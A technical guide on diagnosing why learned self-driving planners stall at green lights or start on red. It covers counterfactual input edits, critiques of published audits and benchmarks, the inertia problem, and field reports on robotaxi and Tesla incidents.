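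If a planner passes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Sixty clean runs therefore give a limit of 5%, and 300 give a limit of 1%. Runs at the same junction are not fully independent. If the 300 runs come from 20 junctions and the planner tends to fail at some junctions and not at others, the limit may be closer to 14%.

These limits apply to one trained network. Another network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights may rely on neighbouring vehicles to a different degree, so it needs its own test.

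### Counting results when neighbours are also stuck

Scripted runs show whether the planner has the fault. To estimate how often it would matter, a tester also has to run the planner in IDM or learned traffic, where a neighbour may fail to start without being scripted to. A broad count of unfinished runs is little use for this estimate. Zhou and colleagues, for example, class a run as "stuck" if the ego vehicle does not collide, leave the road or get within two metres of its goal. That category would include a deadlock, a proper wait behind a broken-down car and a drive that was just slow.

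*COOR-PLT* (2022), a method for controlling groups of connected vehicles at junctions without signals, helps separate these cases. It draws an arrow from each group to the group occupying the space it needs, and identifies a deadlock if the arrows form a closed loop.

The same drawing works at a green light, but the tester looks for a different result. The car behind gets an arrow to the ego vehicle, which is in its way. If the road ahead is clear, the ego vehicle has no outgoing arrow, so there is no loop and it could leave at any time. A standstill counts as a planner failure only in that case. If an arrow runs from the ego vehicle to a stationary lead vehicle, waiting is correct, and the tester should look for the cause further up the queue. If the arrows form a loop through the ego vehicle, the vehicles are physically blocking one another, and the run doesn't show how the planner responds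 to the light.

Discarding every run in which a neighbouring car with a clear road was also stuck, on the grounds that the traffic model has failed, would remove the evidence of the deadlock. Suppose the car alongside fails to start in 10 runs out of 100, and the planner gets stuck in exactly those 10. Discarding them leaves 90 runs, and the planner starts normally in all of them.

The overall figure of 10% is misleading too, because it depends on the traffic model. If the car alongside failed to start in only 1 of 100 runs, the same planner would get stuck in 1% of them. The tester should report the two situations separately: the planner got stuck in all 10 runs in which the car alongside stayed, and in none of the 90 in which it left.

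## Changing the light and the neighbours one at a time

The "wait" and "go" runs show whether a planner gets stuck, but they never combine a red light with moving neighbours, and the ego vehicle's own motion also changes the inputs during a run. A tester can avoid both problems by taking a single moment at the stop line, changing one input, holding the rest fixed and comparing the plans. Such a change is called an *intervention*, and it needs no traffic model.

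### Four versions of one scene

The test uses the same scene as the scripted runs, with the ego vehicle first in line, one car alongside and one behind. The tester makes four versions, one for each combination of a red or green light and still or moving neighbours, and notes how far each plan would take the ego vehicle in four seconds. A car that sets off after half a second and accelerates at 2 m/s² covers about 12 metres in those four seconds. The distances in this table are invented.

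| Light | Neighbours | Sound planner | Confused planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Still | 0 m | 0 m |
| Red | Moving | 0 m | 9 m |
| Green | Still | 12 m | 1 m |
| Green | Moving | 12 m | 12 m |

Both planners give the same plan when the neighbours' motion matches the light, as it does in most recorded moments, and different plans when it doesn't. When the light is green but the neighbours are still, the confused planner moves the car only a metre, which is the deadlock. When the light is red but the neighbours are moving, it plans to drive 9 metres, past the stop line and into the junction, which is the false start.

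Two averages summarise the table. If D is the planned distance, the average effect of the light is

½ · [D(green, still) − D(red, still) + D(green, moving) − D(red, moving)]

and the average effect of the neighbours is

½ · [D(red, moving) − D(red, still) + D(green, moving) − D(green, still)]

For the sound planner, the light has an effect of 12 metres and the neighbours have none. For the confused planner, the light's effect is ½ · (1 + 3) = 2 metres and the neighbours' effect is ½ · (9 + 11) = 10 metres. In the toy planner π = wL + (1 − w)N, the light's share of the total effect is w. In the confused planner that share is 2/12, so it behaves roughly like a toy planner with w ≈ 0.17. A tester can estimate this value without access to the training data.

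The average effects may not show which fault a planner has. Suppose a hesitant planner starts only if the light is green and a neighbour is moving. Its distances, in the order of the table, are 0, 0, 0 and 12 metres. A reckless planner starts if either condition holds, so its distances are 0, 12, 12 and 12 metres. The light and the neighbours each have an average effect of 6 metres on both planners, but the hesitant planner deadlocks and the reckless one runs red lights. The tester should report all four distances so that readers can distinguish these faults.

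Averaging over scenes causes a similar problem. If a planner covers 12 metres beside still neighbours at 90 junctions and does not move at the other 10, its average is 10.8 metres, which looks like mild caution. Counting the scenes that fail is better. A workable rule is to fail a scene if the plan beside still neighbours on green covers less than 80% of the distance beside moving ones, or if either plan on red goes past the stop line. The 80% threshold is a judgement that allows for slight hesitation.

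### Changing movement in an object list

The edits are easiest for planners that read object lists or top-down images, because the tester can write the new values directly. To change a neighbour's movement but not its current position, the tester rewrites its past. In the still version, all its past positions match its current one and its speed is zero. In the moving version, a car that has accelerated from rest at 2 m/s² for one second has a speed of 2 m/s and started one metre further back.

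Some planners receive no information about movement. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) lists only position, heading and class as PlanT 2.0's inputs for each road user. With such a planner, the tester has to place the neighbour further forward rather than change its speed, and the result shows how the planner responds to the neighbour's position.

Moving both neighbours together shows whether their movement affects the planner, but not which car is responsible. Treating the car alongside and the car behind separately gives eight versions instead of four. The tester still needs the versions in which both cars stand still, because a planner may start when either one moves. If the tester freezes only the car alongside while the car behind rolls forward, such a planner still starts and appears not to depend on the car alongside. *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun et al., 2022)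 describes the same difficulty with deleting road users. When two pedestrians block the car's path, deleting one changes nothing.

Before interpreting a difference between plans, the tester needs to know how much the plan varies when nothing meaningful has changed. PlanT 2.0 is sensitive to the order in which road users are listed, although the order carries no meaning. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that reordering alone changed the planned speed by up to 2.0 m/s and the planned path by up to 1.5 metres, excluding the most extreme 1% of cases. They count a road user as relevant only if deleting it changes the plan by more than that.

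This threshold is too coarse for a car at a stop line. PlanT 2.0 takes its planned speed from two points of the plan, 0.75 and 1 second ahead. A car that sets off at once and accelerates at 2 m/s² is moving at about 1.75 m/s between those points, so a real change from standing to starting could be mistaken for noise. The tester can keep the order fixed across all versions, or average the plans over many orders. Measuring the variation again for stationary cars would also help, because the published figures cover driving in general.

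The planner's attention weights cannot replace the edits here. These internal numbers set how strongly each input feeds into the plan, and researchers often use them to show which road users a planner considers. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared three ways of combining the weights with the effects of deletion in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. Settings that found more of the relevant road users also picked out many irrelevant ones. The weights worked well on straight roads with one lane in each direction but less well at junctions.

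### Deleting road users that should not matter

The best-known intervention study in driving deletes neighbours instead of stopping them. Roelofs and colleagues asked people to watch scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording car. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if at least one of them marked it. On average, 87% of the road users in a scene received no mark.

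The team deleted all the unmarked road users and had three forecasting models predict the recording car's path again. If the labels are right, the human would have driven the same way without those road users, so the predictions should not change. Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the real path and the closest proposal.

| Model | Error before | Error after | Average change per scene | Change as a share of the original error |
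|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |

Across the models, including variants trained to predict every road user, the change per scene was 25 to 38% of the original error. The average error rose by only 3 to 6% for the models in the table because many predictions improved, including 43% of those made by MultiPath++. Comparing only the average errors would therefore suggest that the deleted road users hardly mattered.

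Part of the change probably comes from how empty the scenes became. When the researchers deleted only as many unmarked road users as there were marked ones, the average change across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the marked road users changed the error by 0.145 metres. The models therefore respond more to a relevant road user than to an irrelevant one, but they also respond to losing most of the traffic. The researchers suggest that nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data. They also suspect that the models use other vehicles to work out where the road is, even though they receive a map.

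Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, question whether the predictions should have stayed the same. The labellers judged road users one at a time and were not expected to trace chains of influence. In a queue, the first car influences the fourth driver only through the cars between them, so labellers could leave it unmarked. The team also simulated moving crowds, where it could calculate the true effect of each deletion. Removing more than two individually irrelevant neighbours together often changed what the simulated person should do. Some of the 25 to 38% may therefore be a correct response to a scene that had changed. On the team's simulated data, recent models already withstood the removal of irrelevant neighbours fairly well but had difficulty with indirect influence.

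One scene in the 2022 study resembles a green-light deadlock. SceneTransformer failed to predict that the recording car would drive forward while an unmarked road user was in front of it. After the researchers deleted that road user and others, the model predicted the forward path. They suspect a spurious correlation, but because they deleted several road users at once, the scene doesn't show which one caused the failure.

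The benchmark as a whole provides little evidence about deadlocks. Under the labelling instructions, a car directly ahead counts as causal, so it normally stays in the scene. Deleting a car alongside removes both its position and its movement. A tester could still use the labels for a different edit, by selecting scenes in which the recording car leaves first on green and freezing the neighbours not labelled causal where they stood instead of deleting them.

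### An audit that exempts the lead vehicle

Guo and colleagues replace the human labels with a calculation. Their audit, CADET, blanks out one road user at a time and divides the resulting shift in the plan by the largest such shift in the same frame. This gives road user i an influence Iᵢ between 0 and 1. The audit then estimates how plausible it is that the road user could physically affect the drive:

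ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(qᵢ, uᵢ) · kᵢ

Here cᵢ is the detector's confidence that the road user exists, and qᵢ is how far its position and expected movement overlap the ego vehicle's corridor. The urgency uᵢ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer and is 0 if none is coming. The weight kᵢ depends on the type of road user and is higher for pedestrians, for example. The reliance score is

Iᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ)

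where σᵢ measures how much the influence varies between environments such as day and night, and λ sets the weight of that variation. The audit flags a road user as a spurious cue if its score exceeds 0.5. There is one exception: if ρᵢ is 0.6 or more, the score becomes zero, however strongly the planner depends on that road user.

Suppose the detector is 90% sure of a car standing directly ahead of the ego vehicle. The car fills the corridor, so with a weight of 1 its plausibility is 0.9 and the audit cannot flag it. A car alongside or behind has a plausibility near zero, so the audit flags it if its influence is more than half the largest influence in the frame.

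The formula for ρ contains no term for the light, so the exemption applies both to a lead vehicle that drives off on red and to one that stands still on green. Removing the exemption would not help, because with a plausibility of 0.9 and no variation between environments, the score cannot exceed 0.1.

When the ego vehicle is first in line, the audit's result depends on which frame is tested. If the car alongside is pulling away on green, blanking it out removes a confused planner's cue to go, so the plan gets shorter and the audit can flag the car. If both neighbours are standing still, blanking out one leaves the other, so the planner may keep waiting and the audit finds no influence from either car. An audit meant to find the deadlock should therefore test frames from the first second after a neighbour leaves, not frames from the deadlock itself.

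Guo and colleagues do not mention that a vehicle can physically affect the drive and still be the wrong cue. They present the exemption as a safeguard that stops the audit from discarding real causes. Their discussion of scope covers detector errors, road users with too little influence to reach the threshold, and shortcuts spread over many road users. They also consider spurious road users that look moderately plausible. In a simulated test, adding the variation term raised the share of these that the audit caught from 19% to 77%. The term does not help with a lead vehicle, because the vehicle is above the cut-off and a planner may follow it equally closely in all weathers.

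The audit works well on the faults it was designed to catch. The test used 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner that wrongly brakes for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in sunshine. The audit found 89% of the spurious cues, and 95% of the objects it flagged were spurious. Flagging by influence alone found 92% of the cues, but only 34% of its flags were correct. All the planted cues were stationary roadside objects that caused braking, so the test did not include a neighbour whose movement makes the planner start.

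The audit of SparseDrive on real data covered 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detections of road users. It flagged 1.63 road users per frame, compared with 2.26 when using influence alone. These counts should be read with care. Influence is divided by the largest shift, so some road user scores 1 in every frame, even if removing it barely changes the plan. A tester should therefore look at the undivided shifts too.

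Guo and colleagues also had SparseDrive plan again with the flagged road users hidden. They describe its open-loop error as unchanged and conclude that this error does not reveal spurious reliance. But the error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, or 8%, while their stability index rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, or 1%. The index also favours the audit, because it uses the audit's own plausibility term to choose which road users to remove. These figures do not support the conclusion well, although the experiments with blank camera images and altered speeds described earlier do.

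The audit never changes the traffic light, so at best it can show the effect of the neighbours under whatever light each frame contains, which is half of the four-version test. nuScenes doesn't record the light's colour, so even that half would require someone to sort the frames by hand.

### Editing camera images

Changing the light is harder when the planner reads camera images, because the tester has to alter the picture convincingly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) did this with image-generation software. Their planner receives one image from a front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It generates 50 possible five-second paths and selects the one it scores best.

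The researchers started from 1,000 recorded scenes. An object detector listed the objects in each image, a vision-language model proposed at most one change, and an image editor made it. This produced 615 edited images, in which 193 green lights became red and 95 red lights became green. The researchers then ran the planner on the original and edited images with the same past motion and instruction, so any difference in the plan came from the image.

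In the main example, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving forward to a full stop. In another, turning a red light green lengthened the plan. These examples show that the planner can respond to a light, but the paper doesn't give the share of the 288 light edits that changed the plan as they should, so we can't tell how reliably it responds.

Most of the study concerns the planner's internal activity. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses this activity as a small number of active features, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. They measured how much each feature changed when an edit gave the car a reason to stop, such as a red light. They then amplified each feature by hand and measured the change in braking. If the features that respond to a red light also make the car brake, the two measurements should have the same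 sign. The signs matched in 61% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance, and the correlation between the measurements was 0.172. This is weak evidence that these features connect the light to the brakes, and the researchers acknowledge that some of them do not translate cleanly into braking.

These edits come close to the two versions that matter most. The editor changes the light but not the traffic, so turning a red light green above a stationary queue gives still neighbours on green, and turning a green light red above flowing traffic gives moving neighbours on red. But the researchers did not sort the scenes by what the neighbours were doing or by the ego vehicle's place in line. A front camera also cannot show the car behind, and a single image gives only hints of movement, such as brake lights. The study therefore cannot show whether the planner would wait for its neighbours.

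The car's own past motion also complicates the test. The researchers combined 9,000 images with three route instructions and two motion histories, one stationary and one moving. The history alone accounted for 24.0% of the variation in the features, and the image alone for 14.3%. Combinations of the image with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. If the planner stays put after a red light turns green, the cause may be the four seconds of standing still rather than the neighbours. To tell which, the tester has to compare still and moving neighbours under the same history.

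In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six published planners near pedestrians by editing the images, either erasing the pedestrian or darkening the scene to look like night. Darkening moved every planner's path further than erasing the pedestrian did, though a change in lighting should hardly affect a good plan. Where the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the person's actual path, only 15 of 787 responses (1.9%) were real avoidance, meaning the plan shifted and gained at least half a metre of clearance.

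Two parts of their method also work for traffic lights. The first is the comparison with a darkened image. If a change in brightness moves the plan as much as a change from red to green does, the response to the light is not convincing. The second is recording the direction of each change. Of the 121 cases at the recorded speed in which the plan moved noticeably, 43 took the car further from the pedestrian and 42 took it closer. The relevance scores of Guo and colleagues and of Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measure only the size of a change, so a planner that sets off on green would score the same as one that sets off on red. Changes in planned distance along the route also show the direction.

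When a planner outputs a written reason for its plan, that reason can suggest what to edit. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a method that erases the object named in the reason from the image, then runs the model again. If the stated reason changes but the plan doesn't, the reason probably didn't produce the plan. At a junction, a planner whose stated reason for starting is the green light should stop when the tester turns the light red, even if the neighbours in the picture are pulling away.

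### Edits that mislead

An edit can change more than the tester intended. In one failure that Gagvani and colleagues show, the image editor added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. If this happened while the editor was recolouring a traffic light, the light and the neighbours would change together, and the comparison could not separate their effects on the planner.

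Yang and colleagues checked their edits with a separate object detector. It found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of the images after removal and in 89.9% after darkening. They also pasted patches made by the same retouching software onto empty road, and estimated from the planners' reactions that traces of the editing account for 5 to 17% of the removal effect. A tester can run a similar check on a traffic light by having the editing software redraw a red light as red. Any change in the plan then comes from the editing, and a real colour change has to alter the plan by clearly more than that.

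Planners with several cameras need matching edits in every view. Yang and colleagues edited only the front image, so they kept only scenes in which the pedestrian appeared in no other camera. This rarely works for a car alongside, which usually appears in two or three views. A planner that takes video as input also needs the same edit in every past frame. Top-down images need matching edits too, because one signal often controls several lanes, and all of them have to change colour together.

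#### Unfamiliar scenes

The two informative versions are rare in recordings, which is why the fault arises. Their rarity also means that a bad plan in them has two possible explanations. The planner might be waiting for its neighbours, or it might behave erratically in any scene it has rarely encountered. The distinction hardly matters for safety, since a car should start on green beside a distracted driver however rare that is. But the choice of repair depends on which explanation is right, and two additional comparisons help to tell them apart.

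One test deletes both neighbours and keeps the light green. Recordings from quiet hours contain many such starts, so the scene resembles the training data. If the planner covers 12 metres on the empty road but only one metre beside stationary neighbours, it can detect the green light, and the presence of the stationary cars makes the difference. Another test raises the neighbours' speed in small steps, for example from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s. If the planner uses their movement as its cue, it should plan to go further as they speed up, or switch from waiting to driving at a particular speed, whereas erratic plans would show no such pattern.

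#### Signals that contradict the edit

The test makes the light and the neighbours conflict, but every other cue should be consistent with one or the other. A junction usually has several signal heads facing the same approach, and changing only one leaves a red light next to a green one. Pedestrian signals and traffic on the cross street also indicate the colour. If cars are still crossing in front of the ego vehicle after the tester turns the ego vehicle's light green, a good planner will stay where it is. Each neighbour's past positions, listed speed and brake lights also have to match. A car listed at 2 m/s whose position doesn't change is a data fault that the planner would never meet on the road.

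Changing the light in words creates an even sharper contradiction, because the camera images stay the same. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested planners that accept text by asking them to plan as if something in the scene were different, such as a green light being red. Many planners reacted too strongly or returned nearly the same path as before. An unchanged path may mean that the planner ignores traffic lights, but it could equally mean that the planner gives the images more weight than the text. Changing the text is therefore a poor substitute for editing the input from which the planner normally reads the light.

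#### A plan is not a drive

All the image studies described here are open-loop, as is the audit of SparseDrive, so none of them shows what the car would do next. For example, the confused planner's trajectory on green covers one metre in four seconds, which requires a constant acceleration of only 0.125 m/s² from rest. If every new plan has the same acceleration, the car will have crept forward 25 centimetres after two seconds. The planner may then respond to the car's own motion by continuing, and drive off late but normally. Or the controller may filter out such a small acceleration and keep the brakes on, so the car never moves.

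Testing at a single moment also fixes how long the light has been green. Just after the change, human drivers are still reacting, so a planner that copies them well may plan to start slightly later. Recordings hardly ever contain a car that is still stationary ten seconds later with a clear road ahead, so a planner could pass the test at one second of green and fail it at ten. The edits are worth making at both times, with the light's history rewritten to match, before letting the planner drive among neighbours that wait.

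## Ruling out other reasons for standing still

A planner that never starts in the "wait" run may be relying on what nearby vehicles do, but it could also have a different fault, or waiting could be correct. Each fault needs a different fix, so the tester has to find out why the car isn't moving before retraining the planner.

### The inertia problem

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) identified the inertia problem in a network that drove in the CARLA simulator. The network received one camera image, the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left", and it was trained on the driving of a programmed expert. It learned to associate low speed with no throttle. If a car waits 30 seconds at a light, recorded at ten frames per second, "stay stopped" is the right prediction in 299 of the 300 frames.

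The researchers attributed a failure to inertia if the car stood still without applying the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before the run's time limit. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of runs that failed this way rose with the amount of data. The toy planner described earlier shows why more of the same driving doesn't help, but not why it would make things worse. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the variety of the recordings grew too slowly compared with their volume.

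They partly fixed this by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it had to pick up visual cues such as a clear road and the state of the light, but some cars still got stuck. In a new town with new weather, the change raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

The eight-second count records a symptom, so it includes cars that have misread the light or are waiting in a real jam. It also misses cars that stall for a whole green phase but start moving before the time limit.

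#### Reliance on the car's own motion

Planners that take object lists as input can have the same weakness. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested which facts about the ego vehicle a planner needs, and used the results to build their planner, PlanTF. On nuPlan, versions given the car's past motion scored about 90 out of 100 in open loop but only 57 to 61 in log replay. A version given only the car's current position and heading scored 81 in open loop and 86 in log replay.

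Even without the past as input, a planner can still rely too much on the car's present speed, acceleration and steering. In one left turn, the researchers changed only the steering angle, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, and the planned path left the road. They also calculated how far the end of the path would shift for a very small change in each of these inputs. Hiding the inputs at random during training made the path less sensitive to them.

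None of this tested a start at a green light, but a tester can make the same kind of change there. The changes should be fairly large, because a planner might not respond to a change in speed from 0 to 0.1 m/s but switch from waiting to driving at 0.5 m/s. A calculation based on very small changes would then miss the effect.

#### When moving traffic frees a stalled car

A planner stalled by inertia can look as if it is waiting for neighbouring vehicles to move. Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, observed that their simpler planner stalled most often on empty roads in unfamiliar weather. They suggest that the traffic light is the only visible cue there, whereas in traffic the movement of other vehicles can prompt a stalled car to drive off.

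The paper's figures support this only in part. It reports inertia in 40% of runs on empty roads, 20% in regular traffic and 22% in dense traffic. These percentages seem to have been doubled by mistake, because a breakdown of the same runs shows that only 20%, 10% and 11% reached the time limit. Many runs in traffic also ended in a collision before the car could stall. Among the runs without a collision, 22% timed out on empty roads, 15% in regular traffic and 26% in dense traffic. Regular traffic may have freed some cars, but dense traffic shows no such benefit, perhaps because some of those cars were in real jams.

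A tester still has to allow for the possibility, because a planner that moving traffic can release from its inertia would stay in the "wait" run and leave in the "go" run, just as a neighbour-watching planner does. The tester can tell the two apart by changing the ego vehicle's own motion. The table gives invented distances for a four-second plan at a green light with a clear road. "Rolling" means that the tester has rewritten the ego vehicle's speed and past positions as if it were moving at 1 m/s.

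| Ego vehicle | Neighbours | Sound planner | Inertia | Inertia that traffic can free | Neighbour-watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Still | 12 m | 0 m | 0 m | 1 m |
| Rolling | Still | 16 m | 16 m | 16 m | 1 m |
| At rest | Moving | 12 m | 0 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| At rest | None | 12 m | 0 m | 0 m | 12 m |

Editing the car's speed to 1 m/s lengthens the sound planner's path by 4 metres, the extra distance covered in four seconds. The path of a planner with the inertia problem jumps from 0 to 16 metres. In simulation, briefly forcing the car to creep forward has much the same effect as this edit.

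The last row is less reliable than the second, because a planner that has learned to wait for a neighbour to move might also wait when no neighbour is present. A planner can also have both faults, so that either a rolling start or a moving neighbour gets it going. Fixing only one fault would then leave some of the stalls.

A fix for inertia can make a planner more dependent on nearby cars. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* reports that its method failed through inertia in 6% of runs in one CARLA town, compared with 40% for the planner it builds on. A car counted as stuck after 15 seconds at almost zero speed. The method chooses the car's speed from two learned quantities, selected because their past values helped to predict the expert's speed. Both describe nearby cars, mainly those in front, though one also reflects the car behind.

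The researchers left out the light's colour because, in their busy towns, the ego vehicle usually had a car ahead of it near a light. When the ego vehicle is first in line, the part of this planner that sets the speed can respond only to the other cars. The selection test assumes that the inputs include every influence on the speed, but at a traffic light they lack the colour. A tester who saw only the drop from 40% to 6% would not know that the planner might now wait for neighbouring cars to move.

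### A green light that the planner takes for red

A planner may also stand still because it mistakes a green light for a red one. Cultrera and colleagues added a first stage to their planner that decides whether to stop or go, and stalls became much rarer. They then inspected 50 runs in which the improved planner still got stuck at traffic lights, all of them cases of inertia by the eight-second count.

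For each stalled car, they found the part of the image that the network weighted most heavily, then searched the training images for the patches that the network represented most similarly. For cars stuck at a green light, the matches contained a red light in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%. In the examples they show, the network correctly focused on the green light but represented it like the red lights in its training data.

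This suggests that many apparent cases of inertia are failures of vision, though the evidence is indirect. A high weight on a patch does not prove that the patch determined the action, and the researchers did not change the light to see whether the car would then leave. The remaining 23% of cases are unexplained. The low figure for vehicles doesn't rule out neighbour-watching, because the search looks for objects that resemble a reason to stop and would not detect a neighbour's failure to move.

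If the planner receives the light's colour as a separate input, the tester can check the logged value. With a camera-based planner, the tester can keep the light green but make it larger or brighter, or change the weather. If the car then starts while the same neighbouring vehicles stay still, the planner had misread the light. Misreading also tends to recur at particular junctions or in particular weather, whatever the neighbouring vehicles do.

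A planner that has mistaken a green light for red should stay stopped when the cars around it leave. If it follows them, it has a second fault, and it would probably follow them through a real red light too.

### Good reasons to wait

Standing still at a green light can be correct, because a pedestrian may still be crossing, a police officer may be holding the traffic, or the road beyond the junction may be full. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check some of these reasons by calculation. Its method, CCTest, places a car in difficult situations that it should be able to handle safely.

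In the traffic-light tests, the light turns from green to yellow just as the run begins. Yellow lasts 3 seconds, and then all the lights are red for 2 seconds before the side road gets green. The car may enter only if

T(x + c) ≤ 3 + 2 and B(v) ≤ f

Here x is the distance to the junction, c is the distance across it, and T is the time the car needs to cover both. B(v) is the braking distance from v, the car's speed as it leaves the junction, and f is the length of free road beyond it. The car also has to reach the junction before the yellow light ends.

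One of the four systems, Transfuser, never entered the junction in these tests. Its top speed was 4 m/s, so crossing 20 metres would have taken 5 seconds plus the time needed to accelerate. Waiting was therefore correct, although the test doesn't show that Transfuser waited for that reason. Low speed doesn't justify waiting when the light has just turned green and will stay green for 30 seconds, because even a slow car has time to cross.

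In another test, a stationary car just beyond the junction blocked the exit. Two systems, MILE and LMDrive, drove in anyway and got stuck in the middle in all five runs that started from rest. Waiting behind the stop line would have been correct, but a score based only on progress would count it as a stall.

To check whether a planner is stopped out of proper caution, the tester removes the possible reason for waiting, such as a crossing pedestrian or a blocked exit, and keeps the neighbouring vehicles still. A cautious planner then starts, while one that relies on its neighbours' motion stays stopped.

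### Faults after the plan, or in the route

The planner may produce a path that moves off while another part of the system holds the car still. Comparing the planned path with the car's movement shows this. If the plan covers 12 metres in four seconds and the car hasn't moved after two, the fault is in the controller or the vehicle. Cheng and colleagues measured how much the controller can matter by using the recorded human path as the plan. On difficult nuPlan scenarios in log replay, this plan scored 91.6 when the car followed it exactly, but 86.0 with the benchmark's standard controller. These scores cover driving in general, not just starts.

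Some systems also have a safety module that can change the network's plan. InterFuser, which Li, Sifakis and colleagues also tested, has one that adjusts the speed for nearby vehicles and obstacles. If such a module reduces the speed to zero, retraining the network won't help. The tester should therefore save the plan before and after the module acts.

A car may also stay still because it stopped too far back to see the signal or respond to it properly. On longer CARLA routes, InterFuser often halted in the middle of the road before reaching the junction, then waited through several cycles of the light. It timed out on 31 routes across four benchmarks, and the researchers attribute these timeouts to its behaviour at lights. To rule out the stopping position as the cause, a tester should repeat the run with the car placed at the stop line.

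A wrong route can have a similar effect. If the route turns left and the left arrow is red, the car should wait even though the light for through traffic is green. LMDrive often departed from its assigned route. In every run where it approached the traffic light at 4 m/s, it turned right instead of going straight. Before blaming the planner for a stall, the tester should check which way the planned path goes and which signal controls that movement.

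The benchmarks' counts of blocked cars are little help in finding these causes. The four systems were blocked 69 times on the longer routes, but mostly after an accident, when the other vehicle or an obstacle was in the way. In some cases the simulator's background traffic had got stuck.

### A late crossing with no established cause

LMDrive also shows that a failed test may provide little information about its cause. In all 70 runs with room beyond the junction, it started from rest at the yellow light, entered the junction, and was still inside when the side road got green.

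LMDrive should have had just enough time to cover the 20 metres in the 5 seconds available. By the researchers' measurements, it could cover the first 6 metres in 2 seconds and was then moving at 5.4 m/s. At that speed, the other 14 metres take 2.6 seconds, for a total of 4.6 seconds. InterFuser, which had the same acceleration and a lower top speed, cleared the junction in time whenever it had at least 40 metres of free road beyond it.

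LMDrive therefore lost time somewhere, and a reluctance to start would explain it. But when Li, Sifakis and colleagues gave it a constant red light and no other vehicles, it drove straight through from rest, so no other vehicle can have prompted it to cross. Since it ignored the red light, it is unlikely to have been waiting earlier because it mistook yellow for red.

The published verdicts record whether the car cleared the junction in time, not when it began to move. It may have started late, or started promptly and driven slowly. If it started late, the cause could be inertia, slow computation or something else. Its speed and planned paths during the first two seconds would show when it started. It would be worth changing its inputs to find the cause only after establishing that.

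InterFuser and MILE also ran lights that stayed red. The researchers warn that the planners' mostly good results at the changing light may come from a habit of driving through whatever the color. The four-version test described earlier includes red lights because a planner that always leaves on green may not be responding to the light at all.

A single run is also weak evidence for a diagnosis, because CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same situation. The researchers therefore ran each test five times. In identical tests from rest, MILE sometimes cleared the junction in time and sometimes didn't.

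The random seed used in training can matter just as much. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with the same design and data but different seeds. One crashed more often, and the other tended to stop even when there was no danger.

### What field records establish

Reports from public roads describe cars standing at green lights and leaving on red, but they rarely include the information a tester would need to identify the cause. Motor1's account of the 50-minute Waymo standstill is one example.

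Other standstills had causes unrelated to neighbours. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo taxis ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked the road for hours. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and over junctions where a person directs traffic. At such a junction, a car that obeys the light can be wrong whether it goes or stays.

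The records of cars leaving on red come mainly from the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. InsideEVs reports that the regulator counted 19 cases in which a car set off while the light was still red, never came to a complete stop, or misread the signal. The total doesn't show how many could be false starts, because it combines cars that misread the light with cars that may have read it correctly and left anyway.

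NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 44 complaints behind the investigation. In one of them, which vindecoder.site reproduces as *NHTSA ODI #11651551* (2025), a Tesla Model Y waiting to turn left at a red light drove through the light, and cross traffic had to brake hard. The owner did not know why and did not mention whether a neighbouring vehicle had moved first.

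Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, according to the regulator's text, quoted by Captive International. The regulator doesn't give a cause in its account. The cluster might point to a hard-to-read signal or a map error. It would also fit a planner that starts moving when cars in the next lane do, if that lane regularly gets a green arrow first.

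In December 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that its investigation would assess whether the system detects signals accurately and responds to them properly. The regulator had not yet determined whether the cars misread the lights. None of these records establishes that a car waited for neighbouring cars or followed them through a red light.

### From observation to likely cause

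A tester can work down this table from the top, because the first rows need only logs and a look at the scene, while the later ones need edited inputs or new runs. More than one row may apply.

| Observation at a green light | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The network plans to move off, but the car stays | Controller, vehicle or safety module |
| The car leaves once a pedestrian has crossed, the exit has cleared or an officer has waved it on | Proper caution |
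| The planned turn has its own signal, which is still red | Correct waiting if the route is right; otherwise a routing fault |
| The car starts when the green light is made clearer, with the neighbours still | Misread light |
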